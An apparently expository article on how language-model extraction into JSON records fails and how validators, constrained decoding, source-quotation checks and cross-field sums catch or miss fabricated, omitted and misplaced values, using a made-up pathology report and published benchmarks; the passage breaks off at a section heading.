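# Critic agents and feedback loops in structured extraction by language models

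## What structured extraction is and how it goes wrong

Structured extraction means reading a document written for people and filling in the fields of a fixed record, so that a database or another program can use the contents. Cancer registries do this with pathology reports, and lenders do it with credit agreements. Much of the work is still manual. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data from breast cancer* (Shankar, Sundar and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of nine studies, cites error rates of 5 to 20 percent even among experienced abstractors. Manual extraction is also slow. *HUGO-CS* (Price, Miller and colleagues, 2026) collected published experiments on cold spraying, a way of building up metal parts from powder. Extraction took 91 minutes per article by hand and 2.4 minutes with a large language model.

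Language models sometimes invent values or put a real value in the wrong field, and the resulting record looks as tidy as a correct one. Engineers often respond by adding a feedback loop, in which software checks the record, returns any errors to the model and prompts it to extract again.

### A report, a schema and a prompt

Take a short pathology report, made up for illustration:

> Invasive carcinoma of the breast, 2.3 cm in greatest dimension. Nearest resection margin 4 mm. Oestrogen receptor: positive. HER2: pending.

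The margin is the distance between the tumour and the edge of the tissue the surgeon removed. The oestrogen receptor and HER2 are proteins, and doctors choose drugs partly based on whether the tumour carries them. "Pending" means the laboratory has not yet reported the HER2 result.

Models usually return their extractions as JSON, a plain-text format whose grammar Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, sets out. A JSON object is a pair of curly brackets around name/value pairs, with a colon after each name and a comma between one pair and the next. A value can be text in quotation marks, a number, true, false, null (an explicit "nothing here"), a list, or another object. A faithful record of the report would look like this:

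```json
{"tumour_size_mm": 23, "margin_mm": 4, "er_status": "positive"}
```

The number 23 appears nowhere in the report. The model has to convert centimetres to millimetres to get it.

A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and limits that a record must follow. The one below uses keywords from JSON Schema (2020), in which `type` sets the kind of value and `enum` lists the allowed values.

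```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "tumour_size_mm": {"type": "number"},
    "margin_mm": {"type": "number"},
    "er_status": {"enum": ["positive", "negative"]},
    "her2_status": {"enum": ["positive", "negative", "equivocal"]}
  },
  "required": ["her2_status"]
}
```

This schema has a realistic flaw. Every record that conforms must contain one of three HER2 results, and the report supports none of them. The faithful record fails because `her2_status` is missing, and a record with "pending" or null in that field fails too. A more careful designer would add an escape value, a permitted entry meaning that the document gives no answer. Jain, Annambhotla and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction and Triple-Negative Breast Cancer*, which extracted receptor results and tumour sizes from 532 real breast cancer reports.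 They scored HER2 as positive, negative, equivocal or "not reported", and counted "pending" as "not reported".

The last ingredient is the prompt, the text the model receives. The simplest prompt contains an instruction ("fill in this schema from the report and return only JSON"), the schema and the document. Most prompts include more, because a schema lists labels without explaining them. Jain and colleagues included the clinical rules that count an oestrogen-receptor value of 1% or more as positive, and a HER2 score of 0 or 1+ as negative, 2+ as equivocal and 3+ as positive. Price and colleagues added extraction rules and a shortened example of a correct record. Some providers can also enforce the schema while the model writes, by restricting which token may come next (constrained decoding).

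### Five kinds of failure

Extraction from the pathology report can go wrong in at least five ways. Each row of the table shows only the fields at fault, and the last column covers both parsing the text as JSON and checking it against the schema.

| Failure | What the model returns | Does the automatic check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | `{"tumour_size_mm": 23, "margin_mm":` and then nothing | Yes: the text is not JSON |
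| Broken schema rule | `"tumour_size_mm": "2.3 cm"` | Yes: text in a number field |
| Omission | no `margin_mm` at all | No: the field is optional |
| Misplaced value | `"tumour_size_mm": 4, "margin_mm": 23` | No: both are numbers |
| Fabricated value | `"her2_status": "negative"` | No: "negative" is a permitted entry |

Malformed output is the most basic failure, and it is common on large jobs. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models of the time on 35 PDF documents, and 103 of the 210 attempts produced no valid record. In 41 of those, the model returned nothing usable. In 31 it left a comma after the last entry, which JSON does not allow, and in 9 the output broke off partway. The other 22 failed because the document exceeded a provider's length limits. Ordinary code can fix some of these errors. When a reply did not parse, Jain and colleagues'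 program extracted the first object in curly brackets and tried to parse that, without calling the model again.

Broken schema rules are also easy to detect, but a value that breaks one may still be true. In the example, the schema check rejects the tumour size "2.3 cm", which matches the report, but accepts an invented HER2 result. Price and colleagues had a similar problem with field names. Their model wrote `Laser_PWR_Value` where the schema had `Laser_Power_Value`, and a program that matched similar spellings moved such values to the right field in 78 experiments.

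The check catches an omission only if the schema lists the field as required. If the schema had required `margin_mm`, leaving it out would have been a violation, but if the schema also allowed null, the model could have filled the field with null and the margin would still be lost. As models get larger, they seem to stop omitting fields before they stop getting them wrong. In *LLMStructBench* (2026), the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model often omitted required fields and the mid-sized ones did not, but even the largest got at least one field wrong in about half of the test runs.

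Misplaced values are harder to detect because the text is in the document. In *Comprehensive testing of large language models for extraction of structured data*, Grothey, Odenkirchen and colleagues (2025) used 579 prostate cancer reports and found that models confused "Pn1", which means the tumour has grown along a nerve, with "pN1", which means it has reached the lymph nodes. In *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data from breast cancer*, Hart and Bergamaschi (2026) describe a case from their synthetic test texts in which a distance of 8 cm from the nipple was extracted as a tumour position of "8 o'clock".

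Models can misplace values even when they have no document to misread. In *Right Values, Wrong Places*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models 48 finished records and the rules for arranging them, and asked only for the same values in a nested JSON structure. Gemma 4 12B, a smaller open model, kept 97.2% of the values but put 53.4% in the correct place. Most of its misplaced records fell outside the intended structure, so a strict schema could reject them. Other models put records in valid but wrong positions, the equivalent of listing a Class 1 student under Class 2, which a schema check would not catch. The larger Gemma 4 31B got 99.9% right on the same task, so the weakness depends partly on model size. But on another structure, with the same number of levels but different branching, the larger model got only 12 of 24 test cases entirely right.

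A fabricated value has no support in the document. Grothey and colleagues tested for fabrication by running their cancer prompt on ten reports that described no cancer, where "Not mentioned" was the only right answer to every question. GPT-4 fabricated nothing. Llama 3 70B fabricated values in 2% of its responses and Llama 3 8B in 6%, and the older Llama 2 models did much worse. All of these models are now old and ten reports is a small sample, but the test is well designed because any value extracted from these reports must be wrong. Fabrication can also be subtler. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting transcript that gave a product's target market as ages 15 to 35, which one model recorded as 25 to 35.

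A better schema would not close this gap. A validator, the ordinary code that checks a record and returns a pass or an error, compares the record only with the schema. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft standard, formally requires that validation depend on nothing besides the schema and the input, so a validator cannot check the record against the pathology report. Tighter limits can exclude absurd values, such as a tumour two metres across, but 4 mm and 23 mm are both plausible as a tumour size and as a margin.

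Singh and colleagues measured how many errors a schema fails to catch by running 21 models on 5,000 questions about text passages, each with its own schema. GPT-5.4 returned a conforming record 99.97% of the time, but only 82.5% of its values matched the reference answer and only 48.6% of its records were right in every field. Formatting failures can therefore explain almost none of its errors. Some of the gap between conformance and accuracy comes from strict scoring, which gives no credit for "United States" where the reference has "American". The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, which may have lowered accuracy. Even with a generous allowance for both, conformance to the schema is a poor indicator that a record's values are correct.

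### How the loop runs

The pathology report can illustrate the standard parts of a feedback loop. Suppose the extractor, the model that reads the report, first returns a tumour size of "2.3 cm", a margin of 4, a positive oestrogen-receptor status and no HER2 field. The validator finds two errors: the tumour size is not a number, and `her2_status` is missing. The program lists these errors in a retry message and sends it to the extractor. On the second attempt, the extractor returns a tumour size of 23, a margin of 4, a positive oestrogen-receptor status and a negative HER2 status. The validator passes this record, and a loop with no other check would store it and stop.

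Many systems add a critic, a second language model (or the same one with a different prompt) that compares the record with the source and judges whether they agree. A competent critic would flag that the report lists HER2 as pending, and its objection would go into a second retry message. But the extractor now can't satisfy both checks, because the validator rejects the record if the field is deleted, and the critic should reject any other permitted label. A stopping rule ends the exchange, typically when the record passes every check or the loop reaches a fixed number of attempts.

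In this constructed case, the first retry message led the model to correct "2.3 cm" to 23, but also to supply a HER2 result that nobody had reported.

When the attempts run out, the system can repair a wrong value by replacing it with the right one, or withhold it by leaving the field empty or passing it to a person. The swapped lengths can be repaired or withheld, because the right numbers are in the report. For HER2 there is no correct value to substitute, so withholding is the only correct outcome. Price and colleagues used people instead of retries to handle most of what their checks flagged, including unreadable output and suspicious numbers. Some of those flags were false alarms, where the check had rejected a correct value. In one case, the extracted figure for how far pure aluminium stretched before breaking was 60.3%, against an average of 4.7% for similar samples, and the source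 article confirmed it. If a loop had sent that figure back as an error, the model might have replaced it with a wrong one.

Retries can turn unreadable output into readable output. Users of the data need to know whether returning errors to the model also lowers the share of fabricated and misplaced values, or only the share of records that fail to parse. A pass rate doesn't show this, because a record can pass with wrong values, as the second record above did.

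### Precision, recall and yield

Precision, recall and yield measure how well an extraction system performs. Precision is the share of delivered values that are correct. Recall is the share of the values stated in the document that the system delivers correctly. Yield is the share of requested values that the system delivers. The example schema requests four values and the report states three of them, so recall is calculated out of three and yield out of four.

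Suppose the extractor has swapped the two lengths and invented a negative HER2 result, so that only the oestrogen-receptor status is right. The table compares four things a system might do next.

| What the system does | Correct / delivered | Precision | Recall | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers the record as it is | 1 / 4 | 25% | 33% | 100% |
| Withholds both lengths and HER2 | 1 / 1 | 100% | 33% | 25% |
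| Repairs the lengths, keeps HER2 | 3 / 4 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Repairs the lengths, withholds HER2 | 3 / 3 | 100% | 100% | 75% |

Withholding three values raises precision from 25% to 100% without correcting any errors, and only the recall and yield columns show this. Precision alone doesn't distinguish a loop that fixes errors from a filter that discards doubtful values. Full yield would not be a good result either, because a truthful system can reach at most 75% on this report.

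Precision and recall can be calculated the same way for whole records. Price and colleagues checked their model against 80 experiments extracted by hand. The model returned 77, of which 69 matched, so its precision was 69/77, or 89.6%, and its recall was 69/80, or 86.3%. Low precision doesn't necessarily mean that a model made up data. In one article, the model split six experiments into twelve by separating the strength measurements from the hardness measurements, but every number was real.

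Published figures also need care because some studies cannot measure fabrication. Hart and Bergamaschi tested seven models against 6,651 field values that experts had marked in 90 real reports, and the best model recovered 87.7% of them. The experts had marked only what the reports contained, so there would have been no label to check an invented HER2 result against, and the researchers therefore gave no precision figure for the real reports. Studies also define precision and recall differently. Grothey and colleagues counted a wrong answer against precision only if it was outside the list of valid categories, and counted a wrong answer from the list against recall. Under that rule, a fabricated "negative" for HER2 lowers recall but not precision.

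## Checking the output against the schema

Most feedback loops start with a validator because it takes almost no compute and always returns the same result for the same record.

### From parsing to cross-field rules

The pathology schema so far has only types, lists of allowed labels and one required field. To show the other checks, suppose the report is numbered and has one more line, "Lymph nodes: 2 of 14 contain tumour". The hospital extends the schema with a report number in a fixed format, a short free-text diagnosis, two node counts and an upper limit of 300 mm on the tumour size. The table shows a faulty output for each check and the kind of message a Python validator returns.

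| Check | Faulty output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | `{"tumour_size_mm": 23, "margin_mm":` | Expecting value |
| Required field | no `her2_status` | 'her2_status' is a required property |
| Type | `"tumour_size_mm": "2.3 cm"` | '2.3 cm' is not of type 'number' |
| Enumeration | `"her2_status": "pending"` | 'pending' is not one of ['positive', 'negative', 'equivocal'] |
| Pattern | `"report_no": "P26/0417"` | 'P26/0417' does not match '^P[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{4}$' |
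| Length | the whole report pasted into `diagnosis` | the text is too long |
| Numeric range | `"tumour_size_mm": 2300` | 2300 is greater than the maximum of 300 |
| Cross-field rule | `"nodes_examined": 2, "nodes_positive": 14` | nodes_positive exceeds nodes_examined |

Parsing has to come first, because the other checks need an object to inspect. A validator can then collect all the schema errors in one pass. Each keyword applies only to its own kind of value. For example, a maximum of 300 has no effect on text, so "2.3 cm" would pass if the designer forgot to require a number.

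The limit of 300 mm rejects 2300 but accepts 2.3, which the model would write if it copied the centimetre figure without converting it. Price and colleagues added statistical checks to physical limits for their cold-spray data. They rejected porosity close to 100%, for example, and then flagged values more than three standard deviations from the average of the whole dataset, or far from the average for the same class of alloy. These checks sent 32 articles to human labellers, who corrected or confirmed 128 experiments, added 54 and removed 13.

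JSON Schema can express some rules that span several fields. With its if-then keywords, a designer could require a follow-up test result whenever HER2 is equivocal. But it has no keyword for comparing two numbers in the same record, so engineers write those rules in code. In Python they often use Pydantic, a library in which the programmer describes the record as a class:

```python
class Nodes(BaseModel):
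    nodes_examined: int
    nodes_positive: int

    @model_validator(mode="after")
    def check_counts(self):
        if self.nodes_positive > self.nodes_examined:
            raise ValueError("nodes_positive exceeds nodes_examined")
        return self
```

Pydantic runs `check_counts` only after both fields have passed their own checks. The rule catches swapped node counts because a pathologist can't find tumour in more nodes than were examined.

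### Enforcing the schema during generation

Constrained decoding prevents many of these errors instead of detecting them afterwards. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings conform.
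2. Given the text written so far, the grammar engine works out which tokens could come next without breaking the rules. This list is the mask.
3. The model computes its probabilities as usual, and the engine sets those of all the other tokens to zero.
4. The program samples one of the remaining tokens, appends it and returns to step 2. It stops when the model chooses the end-of-text token, which the mask allows only once the record is complete.

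Suppose the output has reached `"tumour_size_mm": ` and the model gives a 70% probability to a quotation mark (the start of "2.3 cm"), 20% to "23" and 10% to "2". The engine masks the quotation mark because the field requires a number, and the other two rise to 67% and 33%. If the program samples "2", the model may well continue to 2.3, which the mask allows because it is a number, even though the value is in centimetres instead of millimetres.

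Masking can also save time. When the grammar allows only one continuation, such as the rest of a field name, an engine can insert it without running the model. The open-source engine Guidance does this. In tests by Geng and colleagues, it took a median of 6.4 milliseconds per token on simple schemas, compared with 15.4 for the same model without constraints.

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation promises that constrained decoding will produce valid JSON with the right field types and every required field. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide makes a similar promise, except when the model refuses a request on safety grounds or the output reaches its length limit before the record is complete. Neither promise covers whether the values are correct.

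Researchers disagree about whether masking also makes the model less accurate. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a model is about to write "89,000", the mask blocks the comma, and the model mistakenly writes "890000". But when they ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on three reasoning tasks, all four engines they tried matched or beat unconstrained generation, with Guidance ahead by about three percentage points on each task. The records in that test had only two fields, so the results are weak evidence about large extraction schemas.

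### Why validation is still necessary

Engines and providers support only part of JSON Schema. Geng and colleagues collected nearly 10,000 real schemas and tested six systems on most of them, recording how many schemas each system accepted and how often the output then conformed. OpenAI's service accepted 89% of a set of function-call schemas, 30% of GitHub schemas with 10 to 30 fields, and 9% of those with 100 to 500 fields. When it accepted a schema, the output nearly always conformed. XGrammar, an open-source engine, accepted 69% of the GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields, but the output conformed for only 41% of those it accepted. These tests date from January 2025 and the systems have changed since, but the two behaviours call for different precautions, because a refused schema stops the program at once, while a partly enforced one produces bad records that only later validation will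 find.

Some of OpenAI's refusals probably came from its own rules for schemas. When the feature launched in August 2024, Willison noted in *OpenAI structured outputs* that every field had to be listed as required and every object had to forbid extra fields. The original pathology schema breaks both rules. To satisfy them, a designer has to make `margin_mm` required but allow null, so the model can still report that there is no margin to record.

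Current documentation shows which checks are likely to go unenforced. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, does not support limits on numbers or text length in its structured outputs, and Databricks does not support patterns, according to its *Structured outputs* page. Anthropic supplies helper software that moves unsupported limits from the schema into the field descriptions, as advice to the model. Some of these helpers then validate the reply against the original schema. According to dottxt, a company that sells a competing service, Google's Gemini silently ignored unsupported keywords as of February 2026. A developer who relies on enforcement alone should check whether the chosen service enforces the 300 mm limit.

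Masking is poorly suited to cross-field rules. A grammar compiled from a schema tracks structure, such as which field comes next, but doesn't normally store the number in an earlier field. An engine that did store it could hide errors. Suppose the model has swapped the node counts and already written 2 for nodes examined. Blocking 14 as the next count would push the model towards some number no greater than 2, and the wrong output would then pass the Pydantic check that would have caught the swap.

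### ExtractBench and very large schemas

*ExtractBench*, Ferguson and colleagues' benchmark of 35 PDF documents, tests how enforcement works on demanding schemas. Its five schemas range from 12 fields for sports results to 369 for the quarterly and annual reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Human annotators spent 68 hours preparing the reference answers. Each field has its own scoring rule: an exact match for an identifier, a tolerance for an amount, and a language model's judgement for free text.

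The scoring also distinguishes between a field with a value, a field set to null, and an absent field. If the reference has a value and the record lacks the field, the error is an omission. If the reference is null and the record has a value, the error is a hallucination (a fabricated value). The distinction is useful because the two errors do different damage, but the paper doesn't report separate totals, so we can't tell which was more common.

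The researchers ran all 210 extractions twice, first with the schema in the prompt and then through each provider's structured-output mode. The number of valid records fell from 107 (51%) to 77 (37%), mostly because providers rejected some schemas. All three rejected the résumé schema, which had produced 26 valid records when it was only in the prompt, and the Claude models succeeded only on sports results. Excluding résumés, the GPT and Gemini models together produced slightly more valid records in structured mode (67) than with the schema in the prompt (64).

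Enforcing the schema raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. On credit agreements, GPT-5's share of correct fields fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that keeping to the grammar may compete with the model's attention to the document, but this is a guess based on ten documents, and GPT-5.2 improved slightly on the same ones. On research papers, where the output must include long lists of citations, GPT-5 rose from 0% to 32.3% and GPT-5.2 from 6.2% to 51.0%. For these models, enforcement seems to have helped most where long outputs had been failing outright.

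No model produced a valid record for the 369-field SEC schema in either mode. In prompt mode, 20 of the 42 attempts failed because of a stray comma and 19 returned nothing usable. The test used models from 2025, and nobody seems to have published results for newer models on the same schema.

The closest evidence comes from LlamaIndex, which sells extraction software. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) built a larger benchmark there, also named *ExtractBench*, with 35 documents whose schemas have more than 150 fields. Gemini 3.5 Flash, called through its structured-output mode, returned nothing for any of them, even a tax form with 152 fields. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 completed that form but failed on the larger ones. Codex with GPT-5.5 completed all 35 documents, as did Qwen3.6 35B, an open model, and both scored above 80 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Qwen used constrained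 decoding through XGrammar. Some models can therefore now handle large schemas, and Gemini's failure looks like a limit of one provider's service rather than of constrained decoding.

By November 2026, the best systems could also fill very long records. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial extraction services and coding agents, which can write programs and check their own output. Several systems scored above 97 on F1 on a group of documents that required an average of about 5,500 values each. Yet the best system overall, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, got only 61 of 100 documents entirely right. The documents were deliberately hard, and the researchers didn't test structured-output modes separately.

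Many of the remaining errors come from misreading a document's own rules. One investment report in the benchmark lists a holding's value as 181,170 and later replaces the whole table with one that gives 164,865. A schema check would accept either figure, but an extractor that misses the note about replacements returns the old one and gets 308 of the document's 3,986 fields wrong.

### Repairs made by code

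A program can repair some failures without a retry or human review. Models often put an introductory sentence or code-block markers around a record, and a program can safely strip these because they lie outside the record. Removing a stray comma before a closing bracket is nearly as safe. For the SEC filings, that repair might have made almost half of the failed outputs readable, although the records could still have broken other rules.

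Repairs that affect values are riskier. If an output breaks off after `"tumour_size_mm": 2`, a program can close the bracket and obtain a valid record of a 2 mm tumour, though the model may have been about to write 23. A program that deletes the letters from "2.3 cm" to satisfy the number rule puts 2.3 into a millimetre field. In both cases, the repair hides a real problem that the validator had found.

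Price and colleagues repaired misspelt field names with a program that moved a value from an unexpected field to a missing one only if the two names scored at least 0.8 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The match between `_Microhardness_Value` and `Deposit_Microhardness_Value`, for example, scored 0.83. The researchers inspected the matches above the threshold and found no mistakes. The same threshold could fail on a schema with shorter names. If a hospital asked for the progesterone receptor, `pr_status`, and the model returned `er_status`, the oestrogen receptor, the names would differ in one character out of nine, so the program would move a correctly labelled value into the wrong field.

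Filling an omitted field is harder to justify, because the document may not mention the item or the model may have missed it. Price and colleagues filled gaps automatically in one situation. For optional steps in the spraying process, the model first recorded whether the step took place and then gave the details. If it answered "false" and left out the details, the program entered them as empty. This is sensible if the "false" is right, but if the model overlooked the step, the repair makes an incomplete record look complete.

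Default values can do more harm. If a programmer gives `her2_status` a default of "negative" in Pydantic, the code fabricates a negative result whenever the model omits the field. A default of null is safer, but it hides whether the model found no answer or skipped the field. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish these cases in their scoring, whereas Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues score an absent field and a null identically. A production system can preserve the distinction by saving the original output before any repair.

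The original output is also worth keeping because a broken schema rule can be a symptom of a bad extraction. After the automatic repairs, Price and colleagues still had 40 articles whose records didn't fit the schema, and people relabelled them from scratch. They found 122 experiments that the model had missed and removed 68 because eight of the articles contained no eligible experiments. Dropping unparsable outputs would also have lost some of the richest sources. Of the 37 articles that produced such outputs, 33 contained usable data, with about eight experiments each, twice the average for the dataset.

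### Errors that pass every check

Even with the added checks, the validator still accepts a record with the two lengths swapped and an invented HER2 result. A cross-field rule that the tumour must be larger than the margin would catch the swap, but it would also reject true reports of small tumours with wide margins. Allowing null for HER2 would let the model record that the result is missing, but an invented "negative" would still pass. A check must compare the record with the pathology report to reject either error without also rejecting correct records.

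## Checking each value against the source text

A source check tests whether a single extracted value appears in the document or follows from something in it. Most source checks need only ordinary code and take little more computation than a text search.

### Searching for the value

The simplest source check is an exact string match, in which a program searches the document for the value's characters. The correct value for the first field, tumour size, is 23 mm, but it is written as "2.3 cm" in the pathology report, so a search for "23" finds nothing and the check wrongly flags the value as an error.

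The program can avoid this by normalising, which means converting the extracted value and the source text to a common form before comparing them. Here it would collect every length in the report, convert each to millimetres and get 23 and 4. A tumour size of 23 would then pass, but some wrong values would also pass.

| Extracted value | Correct? | Exact match | Match after unit conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
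| `"tumour_size_mm": 23` | Yes | Fails | Passes |
| `"margin_mm": 4` | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| `"tumour_size_mm": 4` | No | Passes | Passes |
| `"margin_mm": 23` | No | Fails | Passes |
| `"her2_status": "negative"` | No | Fails | Fails |
| `"her2_status": "positive"` | No | Passes | Passes |

After unit conversion, both swapped lengths pass. The exact match had rejected one of them only because the pathologist wrote in centimetres. The check catches an invented "negative" for HER2 because that word occurs nowhere in the report, but it would miss an invented "positive" because the report uses that word for the oestrogen receptor. Fixed labels can also cause false alarms. A HER2 score of 1+ counts as negative, but a report that gives only the score doesn't contain the word.

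Dates and names need normalising too. A program can treat "3 April 2026" and "2026-04-03" as the same date, but "03/04/2026" is ambiguous unless the program knows the local convention. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which covers extraction from court judgments, matches legal references by identifier or by number and year, so two citations can match even if their wording differs. Hacker groups often have several names. In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) audited extraction from reports on cyberattacks, and one model's measured precision on group names rose from 0.39 to 0.57 on the same output when the scoring program accepted aliases.

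Another option is to have the model copy the text as printed and leave the conversion to code. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues, 2025) does this for invoices and receipts. On the pathology report, the model would return "2.3 cm", and code would find that exact string in the report and convert it to 23. The conversion can still fail, because "1.250" means 1,250 in some countries and 1.25 in others. If the software that reads a scanned receipt misreads a digit and the model corrects it from the image, the check also rejects the corrected value, because the scanned text doesn't contain it.

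Fuzzy matching tolerates such differences by accepting any text that is similar enough. *ConstructCIE* (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used it to score passages extracted from construction accident reports against reference answers, and accepted a similarity of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two strings. This threshold is reasonable for a long sentence but dangerous for a measurement. "2.3 cm" and "2.8 cm" share five of their six characters, so they score 10/12, or 0.83, and would count as a match.

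The choice of threshold also affects how much fabrication a study reports. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) counts a supporting passage from Gemini 2.5 Pro as hallucinated when it doesn't match the source paper closely enough. The hallucination rate was 7.74% at a threshold of 80% and 6.14% at 70%. Excluding passages drawn from tables and figures lowered the rate at the 80% threshold to 1.44%. Much of the apparent fabrication may therefore have come from the difficulty of turning tables into text.

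### Requiring a quotation

Short values such as "4" or "positive" can match a document by chance. A stricter design asks the model to support each value with a verbatim quotation, and a program then finds the quotation's position:

```json
{"margin_mm": {"value": 4, "quote": "Nearest resection margin 4 mm"},
 "tumour_size_mm": {"value": 23, "quote": "2.3 cm in greatest dimension",
                    "start": 34, "end": 62}}
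```

The numbers 34 and 62 are character positions in the report, and the program would add positions for the margin too. The program first checks that the quotation occurs in the document, then that the value agrees with the quotation after any unit conversion. Searching for the value in one phrase instead of the whole document makes chance matches less likely, and a person can go straight to the passage.

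The search for each value must cover only the document, not the rest of the prompt. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026), which tests extraction of clues such as network addresses from malicious scripts, found that text copied from the prompt made up 53% of the false positives from one Qwen3-Coder model and about 8% of those from a larger one.

Some models misquote the source text much more often than others. *PVminerLLM* measured this on patients' messages. With two examples in the prompt, 10.16% of the passages extracted by a 1.5-billion-parameter model were not exact copies of text in the message, compared with 1.87% for a 70-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning (further training on the task) brought the rate below 1.4% for all four models tested.

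Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, required quotations when extracting traits of about 410,000 tropical plants and animals. The model left 37% of the 10.8 million possible entries blank. The program rejected 9.46% because the quotation wasn't in the source text, and only 0.09% because the field or value wasn't on the permitted list.

Some rejections have causes other than fabrication. When Wang searched for the stored quotations again, 90.12% turned up in the species descriptions. More than a third of the misses came from a single field, on trade protection, whose evidence was in another part of the database. Quotation marks stored in a different form caused other misses. Wang also stresses that finding a quotation doesn't prove that the value is correct. Wang checked 100 records by hand and found that the quotation supported the value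 in all of them, but one person's check of a sample this small can't rule out an error rate of a few percent.

Checking quotations can remove more correct values than wrong ones when the model is already accurate. In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two models extract 76 fields from five versions of the records of a vibration test. Their program replaced a value with null if its quotation failed the check against the text. It removed 61 values, 53 of which were correct. In most of those 53 cases, the model had shortened the quotation or left out part of it. Twenty of the 53 came from one model on a version with altered table formatting. Wu and colleagues later accepted quotations with an ellipsis if every fragment appeared verbatim and in the right order.

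#### Grading citations instead of discarding them

A system can also keep a doubtful value and record how well it located the evidence. *TASCopilot* (Jacobson, Purohit and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for neutron-scattering experiments that extracts facts from published papers. The assistant grades each quotation as found in the cited part of the paper, found elsewhere in the paper, matched approximately, or not found. When it finds the passage, it stores the paper's own text and character positions instead of the model's transcription.

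Two of the researchers reviewed 334 extracted facts from 33 papers, starting with the ones the software had flagged. The extractor had marked 268 as supported. Of these, 186 were correct with a sound citation, 27 had the right value but a defective citation, and most of the other 55 were in the wrong field, too vague or unsupported by the quotation. A loop that rejects every value with a defective citation will therefore discard some correct data.

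The location check flagged 36 of the reviewed facts, and the reviewers had found fault with 30 of those. It caught 19 of the 41 citation defects. Of the 22 it missed, 16 had a faulty quotation that the software had already replaced with a passage from the paper, and six had no quotation.

Jacobson and colleagues then rewrote the prompt to require a short exact quotation for every fact. In a random sample of 59 new records, 56 (95%) were correct with a sound citation. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 69%, because the first review had started with suspect facts. Of the remaining three records, one had the right value but a scanning error in the quotation. The other two had values in the wrong field, with an abbreviation entered as a chemical composition in one and an applied strain entered as the form of the sample in the other.

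Arvan, Feinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, plan a stricter rule for clinical notes. Their model will tag phrases in each note, and the program will discard any phrase that doesn't appear there verbatim. They will separately count errors in which the phrase is in the note but the model misinterprets it. For example, the model could tag "joint hypermobility" in a note that says "no joint hypermobility", and the phrase would pass the verbatim check. The paper is a study protocol, so it has no results yet.

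### Sums and other relationships between values

Invoices suit cross-field rules because the line items should add up to the subtotal, and the subtotal plus tax should equal the total. If a model swaps the subtotal and the total, both numbers pass a source check but fail these rules. The rules would miss a swap between the prices of two items, because the sum stays the same.

Hemmer and colleagues built a 53-field schema around such equations and tested it on two public sets of receipts, CORD and SROIE. Their program first checked that the output was valid JSON and that every value appeared verbatim in the text. It then converted the values to numbers, calculated missing ones where it could, and tested the equations with a tolerance of 0.5% for rounding. It kept the receipts that passed and dropped the rest, without ever prompting the model for corrections.

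The table shows F1 for the receipts that remained after each stage. The share kept is in brackets.

| Model and receipts | All receipts | After the source check | After the sums as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, CORD | 60.0 | 65.0 (76%) | 69.3 (25%) |
| Ministral 8B, SROIE | 39.4 | 48.1 (41%) | 52.7 (12%) |
| Pixtral 12B, CORD | 69.0 | 70.3 (83%) | 74.0 (44%) |
| Pixtral 12B, SROIE | 40.5 | 42.9 (56%) | 45.4 (20%) |
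| Fine-tuned Ministral 8B, CORD | 95.7 | 95.7 (100%) | 98.1 (85%) |
| Fine-tuned Ministral 8B, SROIE | 80.6 | 83.0 (61%) | 90.6 (46%) |

Scores rose in every row, but only because the checks withheld some receipts. Pixtral got 2% of the CORD receipts completely right. After filtering, 4.5% of the remaining receipts were completely right, but only 44% remained, so the correct ones were still 2% of the original set. On SROIE, the fine-tuned model got 16.9% of the receipts completely right, but the checks removed almost a third of those, so the correct receipts that remained made up 11.7% of the original set.

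Some of these false alarms are unavoidable. Of the reference records that a person had corrected, 3.5% in CORD and 4.5% in SROIE still failed the equations. The most common cause was confusion between commas and full stops, but a few shops had added up their receipts wrongly.

A record can also satisfy all the equations and still be wrong. The program tests an equation only if every field in it has a value, so a model that extracts very little has few chances to fail. If the model extracts the line items but no total, the program calculates the total from the items, so the two always match.

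Hemmer and colleagues also tried drawing 16 answers per receipt and keeping one that passed. With Pixtral, this raised the share of CORD receipts kept from 44% to 83%, while F1 fell from 74.0 to 71.5. On SROIE, the share rose from 20% to 51% and F1 fell from 45.4 to 41.9. Repeated attempts can therefore recover many of the lost receipts, but some of the extra records that pass are worse. The models tested were small ones from 2024, and stronger ones would presumably lose fewer receipts to begin with.

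### What share of errors a source check can reach

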